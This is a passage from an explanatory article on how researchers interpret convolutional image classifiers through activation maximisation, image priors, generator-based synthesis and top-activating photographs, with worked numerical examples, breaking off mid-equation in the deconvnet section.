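# Explaining Convolutional Image Classifiers through Activation Maximisation, Feature Correlation and Explanatory Graphs

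## What a convolutional classifier computes and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers, passes it through a stack of layers and returns one score for each category it can recognise. The layers consist of small pattern detectors called filters, whose numbers come from training on labelled photographs, not from a programmer. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that neurons in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars within a small patch of the visual field. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima arranged artificial detectors of this kind in layers. Yann LeCun and collaborators trained such networks to read handwritten ZIP codes in 1989, and in 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, made the approach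 central to computer vision. It is still central today, alongside a newer design, the vision transformer.

A trained convolutional image classifier contains thousands of internal detectors that nobody specified. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers have tried three main ways to find out what these detectors do. They find or synthesise the images that activate a detector most strongly, correlate its activity with known properties of images, or organise recurring activity into a graph of object parts.

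### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Early image classifiers treated these numbers as one long list. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining such a network would not change its accuracy, so it makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. A convolutional layer uses this information by sliding a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

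Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* works through a patch of nine pixels and a filter of four weights:

$$
\text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{output}=\begin{pmatrix}19&25\\37&43\end{pmatrix}
$$

The sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19 with the filter over the top left corner, 25 one step to the right, and 37 and 43 at the two positions below. These sums form a grid called a feature map, where each value measures how strongly the filter responds at that position.

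These weights are arbitrary, but others detect something recognisable. The filter (1, −1) subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On an image of a black vertical band on white, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 throughout, so the filter detects only vertical edges. The textbook then gives a small example of training, which starts from random weights and uses only the image and the desired output. After ten small corrections, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. In a real network, nobody supplies the desired output of each filter, and the only target is the correct label at the end of the network.

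After computing the sum, the layer adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In the edge example, ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the filter responds only to edges that run from white to black.

A layer holds many filters, and the feature map that each one produces is a channel. A filter in a deeper layer spans all the channels of the layer below, so a 5×5 filter on top of 64 channels has 1,600 weights. If $a_i(p)$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$, then channel $j$ of the next layer is

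$$
a'_j(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{d} w_{ij}(d)\,a_i(p+d)\Big),
$$

where $d$ runs over the cells of the filter, $w_{ij}(d)$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the bias. This is how detectors combine: a channel can respond to "curve here, and another curve just below it" because its weights are large for those channels at those offsets.

Pooling shrinks the maps between some of the convolutional layers. The common version, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which preserves the strength of the response but loses its exact position. The small map above would shrink to the single number 43.

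Each value in a feature map depends only on part of the image, its receptive field. The value 19, for example, depends on four pixels, and a second 2×2 filter applied to the four outputs would give one number that depends on all nine. Receptive fields grow with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) show how to calculate them for whole architectures in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. At the last feature map, the receptive field is 195 pixels across in AlexNet and 483 in the deeper ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 field is wider than the 224-pixel images that such networks usually receive. These figures are upper limits. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and the region that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

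At the top, one or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer below, turn the feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into probabilities:

$$
P_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{z_n}}.
$$

Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 67%. If the dog and car logits drop to −1 and −2, the probability of "cat" rises to 94%, although its logit is still 2.

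The word "neuron" is ambiguous in this literature. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlexNet has 650,000 neurons, counting every position of every feature map separately. But all positions in a map share one filter, and most explanations concern the filter, so a unit here means one whole channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A unit's activation is its value on a given image. A channel produces a grid of values, so researchers usually take their mean or maximum.

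### The networks and datasets that recur

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from four networks and two collections of photographs.

- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and about 60 million weights.
- VGG-16 (2014) is deeper and very regular: thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, then three fully connected layers.
- Inception V1 (2014), also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side in each block and joins their outputs. Its layers have names such as mixed4e, and "4e:55" means channel 55 of that layer.
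- ResNet-50 (2015) has fifty layers in blocks, each of which adds its result to its own input.
- ImageNet holds more than 14 million labelled photographs, mostly of objects and animals. Classifiers usually train on a subset with 1,000 categories.
- Places holds photographs with labels for the kind of scene, such as a kitchen or a forest path. The version called Places365 has 365 kinds.

There is little evidence on whether findings about one network carry over to another. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the internals of Inception V1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, appear in several architectures and in networks trained on Places365, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

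### What training leaves open

Training adjusts all the weights together, in many small steps, to reduce the errors in the final class probabilities. A network trained this way is discriminative, meaning that it learns only to tell the classes apart and can ignore anything that does not help it do so. For example, if every photograph of a fish in the training set also showed a human hand, a hand detector would work as well as a fish detector. A generative network, by contrast, produces images, so it has to account for the whole appearance of what it depicts.

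Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a network trained to recognise attributes of faces, including whether a person was wearing lipstick. Masking the mouth in a photograph, or pasting in another mouth, barely changed the lipstick score. The network was using other parts of the face that tended to go with lipstick in the training images. Its accuracy on test images did not reveal this, because the same correlations held there.

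A convolutional classifier's features therefore need not match human concepts, and even a complete list of them need not describe the object. The categories also shape the features. About a hundred of the ImageNet classes are kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues find that many units in Inception V1 are devoted to dogs.

How closely the features match human concepts is therefore an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. After studying individual units for thousands of hours, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical unit, or failing that some combination of units, is understandable. They also cite sceptical researchers who argue that these networks rely mainly on texture and on patterns people cannot perceive, and that units that seem meaningful may not be what they appear.

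### Three questions about a unit, and a different question about a prediction

The direct way to find out what excites a unit is activation maximisation, which searches for the input that produces the highest activation, either among real photographs or by adjusting the pixels of a synthetic image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues for synthesis because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of boats usually include water, so real photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to.

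One can also ask which known property of images the unit's activity tracks. Answering this requires photographs in which people have marked concepts, which here means properties they can name, such as a colour, a texture, a part, an object or a scene. The answer is a word and a measure of agreement, which makes units easy to count and compare. But a unit can agree well with a label without detecting what the label names. A fur detector, for example, will agree well with the label "dog", and Olah and colleagues observe that people often lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates highly with an object. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but people have no words for, which no list of labels will contain.

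How units relate to one another also needs explaining, and examining them one at a time cannot show this. In Inception V1, a unit in layer mixed4c responds to cars partly because its weights connect it to wheel detectors at the bottom of its convolutional window and to detectors for car windows at the top. Explanatory graphs record similar relations. Zhang and Zhu say the graphs are meant to show how many distinct patterns each filter responds to, which patterns occur together when an object part is present, and where those patterns lie relative to each other in the image.

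These questions can have different answers for the same unit. A synthetic image might show spokes and a dark rim while the best-matching label is "car", because nobody marked wheels in the dataset.

All of this differs from explaining a single prediction, which is usually done with a saliency map, a heat map laid over one photograph. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, or how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A heat map for the lipstick network could show that a particular score depended on the region around the eyes, but not which units carried that dependence or what those units do on other faces. Someone who knows that a unit detects eyes still doesn't know whether it contributed to this score. Barez and colleagues add that different heat-map methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction,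 and that some produce maps that are insensitive to the network's own weights.

### Polysemantic units, directions and modules

The individual units discussed so far may not be the right things to explain, because some units respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. These units are called polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 of Inception V1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to Olah and colleagues, it is not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share, since synthetic images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. Polysemantic units also make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

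One explanation is that the network stores more features than it has units. Mixed4c has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the observed polysemanticity, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, suppose a layer has two units, and one concept raises both of them while another raises one and lowers the other. Both units then respond to both concepts, even though the layer has enough units to give each concept its own.

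In that example neither unit stands for a concept, but their sum and difference each do. A weighted combination of the units in a layer is called a direction because the activations of a layer with $n$ units form a point in $n$-dimensional space. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which is some reason to expect single units to be special, but researchers have had to measure whether they are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions.

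A polysemantic unit may also be separable by its inputs. Before the ReLU, its value is a weighted sum over the previous layer, and different concepts may contribute through different terms of that sum. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) takes the image regions that excite a unit most, groups them by which lower units excited it, and gives each group a subunit with its own share of the incoming weights. In the paper's illustration, one unit becomes separate subunits for dogs, violins and oceans. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits together reproduce the original pre-ReLU value exactly. The grouping assumes that different concepts excite the unit through different lower units.

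The opposite approach is to look for larger pieces, called modules. A module is a group of units that does an identifiable job and depends little on the units outside it. A group can meet the first condition without the second. For example, Inception V1 contains one set of units for dog heads that face left and a mirror-image set for heads that face right. Each set has a clear job, but Olah and colleagues find that the two inhibit each other over several layers, so neither is independent of the other.

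Independence is easier to test in a generative network than in a classifier. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, record the values of a group of channels while the network produces one image and insert them while it produces another. If the group is a module, the result should be a plausible hybrid, such as an object from one image against the background of the other, which anyone can judge by eye. After the same swap in a classifier, one can inspect only the class scores and the activations of later layers, and those activations themselves need explaining.

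## Synthesising the image that excites a unit most

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a single image in many small steps.

### The objective and the update

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. The search needs some limit on the size of the pixel values, because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum of a first-layer unit, and its activation then has no maximum. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the unit on image $x$, the image they looked for is

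$$
x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x),
$$

where $\rho$ is the average norm of the images in the dataset. For a first-layer unit the answer is the filter itself, scaled to length $\rho$. With the edge filter (1, −1), and pixel values measured from mid-grey, the best two-pixel patch is bright on the left and equally dark on the right.

Deeper units have no such formula, so the search climbs by gradient ascent:

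$$
x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.
$$

The derivative contains one number per pixel value, which measures how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which computes the weight corrections during training, also computes all of these numbers in one backward pass. The step size $\eta$ is chosen by trial and error. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image to norm $\rho$ after every step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

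Their networks were not convolutional and had learned without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12×12-pixel patches of photographs. Nine random starts usually led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, which surprised them because a unit's activation could have more than one peak. The agreement disappeared on 20×20 patches.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

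$$
I^*=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|_2^2,
$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of large pixel values. The network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end. The classes were often recognisable, but the pictures were disjointed, with several ostrich heads and no bodies, for instance.

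### Why the unconstrained search ends in noise

In their survey of the method, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from random pixels and, without any penalty, maximise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The network classifies the resulting image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

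One reason is the size of the search space. CaffeNet takes colour images of 227×227 pixels, so the search can adjust 154,587 numbers independently, and hardly any combination of them looks like a photograph. Training on photographs doesn't directly constrain how the network responds to the other combinations.

The gradient also favours fine patterns. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this to pooling and to strided convolutions, in which the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels twice and their neighbours once. The pixels covered twice tend to receive larger corrections, which build up into a checkerboard pattern in the image. The essay acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out that neural networks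 are more generally sensitive to small high-frequency changes. The same sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible, in which a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Networks trained to resist such changes produce less high-frequency noise, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

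The noise image therefore solves the problem as stated, since it does excite the unit, but it gives little idea of what the unit responds to in photographs.

### Image priors

To get recognisable pictures, researchers add an image prior, either as a penalty $R(x)$,

$$
x^*=\arg\max_x\; a(x)-R(x),
$$

or as an operation $r$, such as a slight blur, that they apply to the image at every step:

$$
x_{t+1}=r(x_t)+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.
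$$

The second form also allows operations that have no derivative.

A norm penalty adds the term $-\lambda\|x\|^2$ to the objective. Its derivative is $-2\lambda x$, so each step shrinks every pixel value by the same proportion, and only values that the unit's gradient keeps pushing up stay large. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture but does little against moderate noise.

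The total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 and a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 both have a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore suppresses rapid alternation without favouring a soft edge over a sharp one.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several priors, including a small Gaussian blur at each step. Blurring removes high-frequency noise but also blurs real edges. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges better.

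**Random jitter, scaling and rotation** shift, resize or turn the image slightly before each step of the search, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes keep getting stronger. A checkerboard that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's strides stops doing so when the image shifts by one pixel.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared several of these priors on the same classes. Total variation alone looked as good to them as total variation with jitter. Blurring worked equally well if they combined it with jitter and gradually reduced the blur during the search. Jitter made the images crisp, but the colours stayed unnatural and the same fragment still appeared many times. They acknowledge that they judged these results by eye.

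The repeated fragments have two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local cues, such as the shiny skin of a pepper, and not the shape of the whole. Or it may have learned the shape, but a search that changes pixels separately can raise the score more easily by starting another pepper than by completing the first. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reduced the repetition by producing a blurred object first and then refining mostly the centre of the image. Their result counts against the first explanation, because it shows that the same network can yield whole objects under a different search, although the bias towards one central object comes from the style of ImageNet photographs.

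#### Searching among waves instead of pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so adjusting each pixel separately is an inefficient way to get from one plausible image to another. *Feature Visualization* proposes adjusting the image's Fourier components instead. These are waves that add up to the image, from slow ones that span the whole picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The method scales the waves so that the slow ones, which carry most of the energy in natural images, change more at each step. For colour, it adjusts combinations of red, green and blue that are uncorrelated in the training set.

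Most images in the essay come from 2,560 such steps. Before each step, the procedure pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Changing the controls alters the route of the search, and perhaps which maximum it reaches, but not which images are maxima. The essay leaves open whether the controls help only by speeding up the search or by steering it towards some maxima over others, since the activation was still rising slowly after very long runs.

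#### MACO: natural magnitude, free phase

Fel and colleagues found that this method fails on newer networks. They generated an image for every ImageNet class from a vision transformer and averaged the images' frequency spectra. The synthetic images had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs do. They suspect that in very deep networks the preference for low frequencies is too weak to suppress the high ones.

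Their remedy, MACO, makes the preference absolute. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches over the phases alone:

$$
r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ImageNet}}\,|\mathcal F(x)|,\qquad
\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\; a\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big).
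$$

$\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The method has no penalty weight to tune and half as many variables to optimise. Its only transformations are added noise and a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class images per network and gave them to six other classifiers. For images made from ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, the six classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases with MACO and 20% to 64% with the older Fourier method. MACO's images were also closer to real photographs of the class in the network's intermediate layers. For this network, MACO only slightly improved FID, another standard measure of similarity to photographs, from 318 to 313 (lower is better). MACO has some built-in advantage on such measures because it copies its magnitudes from photographs.

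Making an image more realistic can also make it excite the unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed the crop and then the noise from MACO on a vision transformer, the class logit rose from about 5 to 8 and then to 12, while the images became less like real ones. Fel and colleagues add that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show a spurious feature that the network relies on. In that case the constraint would hide what the user needs to see.

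It is also unclear how badly the older method fails. Zhu and Cangelosi ran a Fourier search without fixed magnitudes for 1,000 steps on several networks, including ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. They report red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly" on every network, with more diffuse images from the transformer. They judged the images only by eye, but their result fits badly with the claim that no amount of random transformation can make the method work. Fel and colleagues' own scores also fit badly with that claim, since two of the six classifiers recognised at least 60% of the older method's ResNet50V2 images.

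### Searching among the images a generator can produce

These priors each describe natural images with a simple rule, whereas a generator network learns the regularities from photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator $G$ that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. $G$ had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. During its training, another network learned to tell its output from real photographs, which pushed $G$ towards producing realistic images.

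The search then adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

$$
h^*=\arg\max_h\; a(G(h))-\lambda\|h\|.
$$

The gradient passes from the target unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The penalty is small ($\lambda=0.005$), and the search clips every number in the code to a range typical of real images. One change to the code alters many pixels together, so whole objects appear instead of scattered fragments. Generators that start from the codes of convolutional layers work less well and tend to repeat fragments, possibly because each number in such a code affects only a small area.

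#### Ascent as sampling

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, give the method a probabilistic reading that covers most of the priors above. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $p(y\mid x)$ the classifier's probability for class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the images of that class have the distribution

$$
p(x\mid y)\;\propto\; p(x)\,p(y\mid x).
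$$

One can draw approximate samples from it by repeating the step

$$
x\;\leftarrow\; x+\alpha\,\nabla\log p(x)+\beta\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\text{noise}.
$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The $\alpha$ term moves the image towards natural images, the $\beta$ term moves it towards the class, and the noise keeps successive samples different. Setting $\alpha=0$ and removing the noise gives the unconstrained search, which in effect treats all images as equally likely. A bell-shaped $p(x)$ centred on zero has a log-probability proportional to $-\|x\|^2$ plus a constant, so the norm penalty of Simonyan and colleagues amounts to assuming that natural images are scattered around the average image with no other structure. This helps explain why the penalty removes so little.

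A better $p(x)$ is hard to write down, but the step needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove artificial noise from its input, approximates this gradient. If its output is $R(x)$ and the noise had variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient is about $(R(x)-x)/\sigma^2$, so the network's correction to an image points towards more probable images. Applying this method directly to pixels gave poor images and moved slowly from one to the next. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues got much better results by searching over the generator's codes and using the generator together with its encoder as the denoiser.

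The sampler's images are also more varied than those from the original search. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the 2016 generator search nearly always produced a close-up of one plant on a green background, much like the nine photographs that excite the unit most. The sampler's images varied about as much as random photographs of cardoons. Sampling therefore shows what is typical of the class, but activation maximisation in the strict sense means finding an extreme case, as pure ascent does.

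#### The picture may come from the generator

If the generator can produce only realistic objects, a realistic object in the result may be due more to the generator than to the unit. Fel and colleagues therefore reject generators, arguing that nobody can separate the two contributions.

The best evidence that the generator doesn't fully determine the images comes from an experiment in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised its units with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The images had the swapped colours, which nothing in the generator's training favoured. A generator trained on ImageNet also produced recognisable ballrooms and jail cells for a scene classifier.

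These results show that the target network has a large influence on the image, but they do not establish where a particular detail comes from. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that grass in a synthetic image of a lawn mower is evidence that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it may add grass whether or not the unit responds to it. Image quality also needs cautious interpretation. It fell as the target's architecture became less like that of CaffeNet, from which the generator had learned, so poor images of a ResNet need not mean that its features are poor. The team also chose the search settings by how good the images looked, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

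Recent versions use text-to-image models. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, generate an image that excites chosen units of a classifier. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that relying on a text prompt loses a little information for class outputs, whose labels are already words, but a lot for internal units. It proposes guiding the image directly, as one of several new methods that aim to match the distribution of natural images that excite a unit.

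### Choosing what to maximise

The number $a(x)$ can be anything the network computes from the image. For a convolutional channel, one can maximise its value at a single position, which produces a pattern that fills only that position's receptive field. One can also maximise the mean over the whole feature map. The pattern then tends to repeat across the image, because every position contributes. Most images in *Feature Visualization* were made by maximising a whole channel. The DeepDream technique maximises the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer.

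Activation maximisation can also target a direction instead of a single unit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the cosine similarity between a layer's activations and a direction $v$ that stands for a concept such as "boat". Without random transformations, this produces the same kind of noise as it does for single units. Directions learned from whole photographs produced images with more background, such as water around boats, than directions learned from the outlined objects alone.

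Much current work synthesises images that excite the features of a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *SALVE* (2025) uses a norm penalty, total variation and random transformations, while *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses a Fourier search. These priors date from the previous decade, when the usual target was still a single unit.

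Maximising sparse-autoencoder features instead of single units can change the results a great deal. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took the six units that contributed most to a prediction, used MACO to synthesise an image that maximised their sum, and gave that image back to the classifier. Six units were usually enough to reproduce the class in ResNet-50, which returned the original class 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. With six sparse-autoencoder features instead, the transformer's rate rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%.

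#### Class score or class probability

For an output class, the target can be the logit or the softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less striking.

There may be a more mundane reason for that. The gradient of the probability $P_k$ is

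$$
\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x}=P_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}-\sum_j P_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Big).
$$

At the start of a search over 1,000 classes, $P_k$ may be about 0.001, and the factor in front makes the steps a thousand times smaller. Maximising $\log P_k$ removes this factor and leaves the bracket unchanged. The sampling formula also uses $\log P_k$. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues found that maximising it worked well with their generator. According to *Feature Visualization*, an equivalent change gave no clear improvement without a generator.

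Maximising the logit has its own weakness, because it does not discourage features that other classes share. The survey gives the example of two antelopes: maximising the "hartebeest" logit is likely to produce an image that also strongly excites "impala". The impala logit can even end up higher. Suppose an image contains an amount $h$ of horns and tan coat and an amount $f$ of long face, with $h, f \ge 0$ and $h^2+f^2\le 1$. Let the hartebeest logit be $2h+f$ and the impala logit $3h$. The hartebeest logit is highest at about $h=0.89$, $f=0.45$, where it is 2.24, but the impala logit there is 2.68. If these are the only two classes, the network classifies this image as an impala. Maximising the hartebeest probability instead gives $h=0$, $f=1$, where the hartebeest logit is 1 and the impala logit is 0.

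Maximising the probability of the hartebeest class shows what sets it apart from other classes. The resulting image contains only what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala, and nobody would recognise an antelope in it. Maximising the logit instead shows what raises the class's score. Maximising one class's logit minus another's isolates the difference between the two.

### Units with more than one facet

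A unit can respond strongly to several kinds of image, called facets. A "grocery store" output, for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front. A search that produces a single image will miss some of these facets.

Take a unit with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that computes

$$
a(x,y)=\max(3x,\,2y),\qquad x^2+y^2\le 1.
$$

An ascent from (0.5, 0.5) begins where $3x=1.5$ and $2y=1$, so the activation depends only on $x$ and the gradient is (3, 0). The point moves right until it reaches the circle. After that, each step pushes it further right and the limit pulls it back to the circle, so $y$ shrinks, and the ascent ends at (1, 0) with activation 3. An ascent from (0.1, 0.9) begins where $3x=0.3$ and $2y=1.8$, so the gradient is (0, 2), and the same process ends at (0, 1) with activation 2.

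Both points are local maxima, since every small allowed move away from them lowers the activation. Anyone who sees only (1, 0) will conclude that the unit detects $x$ and miss that (0, 1) excites it two-thirds as much. More random starts help only if one keeps all the results. Among starting points spread evenly over the quarter of the disc where both inputs are positive, about 63% lead to (1, 0), so a few starts would probably find both maxima. Keeping only the strongest result, as Erhan and colleagues did with their nine, would then discard (0, 1). Averaging the two solutions gives (0.5, 0.5), which excites the unit less than either.

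In real networks, random starts often fail even to reach the second facet. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* therefore chooses the starting points deliberately. For an output class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations of layer fc7 for each.
2. Compress these lists to 50 numbers and then to points on a plane, so that photographs with similar activations lie close together.
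3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start a separate ascent from each average.

For "grocery store" this gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper" it gave red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. Colours and overall composition also improved, perhaps because the search no longer combined several kinds of image in one. Some of the grocery images excited "custard apple" or "fig" more than "grocery store", which is another effect of maximising a logit.

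The averages serve as both a starting point and a prior, since they bring in the layout and colours of real photographs. The search then alters them. When it started from a blend of two ostrich photographs, it settled on one kind of scene or the other and redrew the birds. When it started from stuffed peppers, it produced a whole pepper, which could mean that the unit ignores the stuffing or just that more starting points lead to the whole-pepper maximum. The method gives up an advantage of synthesis because it can only start from facets that some collection of photographs contains. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters.

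Another remedy is to optimise several images together and reward differences between them. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, search for a batch of images that all excite a unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. *Feature Visualization* compares which channels of a layer are active together in each pair of images, and subtracts the similarity from the objective. In one case, a single image optimised for an Inception V1 unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Diverse images showed that the eyes were optional and that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. A real photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also excited the unit.

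The weight of the diversity term is hard to choose, as the two-input unit shows. Suppose the search chooses two points with no negative coordinates to maximise the sum of their activations minus $c$ times their cosine similarity. Two copies of (1, 0) score $6-c$, and one point at each maximum scores 5, so the second facet appears only if $c$ is greater than 1. In a real network nobody knows the corresponding threshold, and too much weight produces differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports unrelated eyes appearing in images for this reason.

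These methods fail altogether on some units. For one unit in fc6, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found strong responses to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. But ascent from the average of the faces, or of the vehicles, always produced much the same image, something like a turtle wearing goggles. The unit might respond to a rounded outline that all these photographs share, or to several unrelated things, one of which dominates the search. Heat maps over the photographs did not show which explanation was right.

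## Reading a unit from its activity on real images

The photographs of turtles, divers, bells and trucks that strongly activated the fc6 unit came from a simpler procedure than synthesis. Researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the ones with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating images. For a convolutional channel, they often crop each photograph to the receptive field of the position with the highest activation.

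This method needs no image prior, and it can reveal several facets of a unit at once. But it may not reveal which part of the picture the unit responds to. If every bird in the dataset sits on a branch, the top images for a bird detector look just like those for a unit that needs both a bird and a branch. Photographs of branches without birds would expose a branch detector, but only if the dataset has enough of them. Otherwise, someone has to trace the activation back to particular pixels or change the photograph and see how the activation responds.

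### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of a trained classifier in reverse:

1. Run a photograph through the classifier. For every block that max pooling reduces to one number, record which position held the largest value. These records are the switches.
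2. In the layer of interest, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Undo the convolution. Each value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

In the nine-pixel example from the first section, the filter produced 19, 25, 37 and 43, and max pooling kept the 43. The switch records the bottom right position, so the reverse pass puts 43 there and adds 43 copies of the filter to the four pixels beneath it:

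$$
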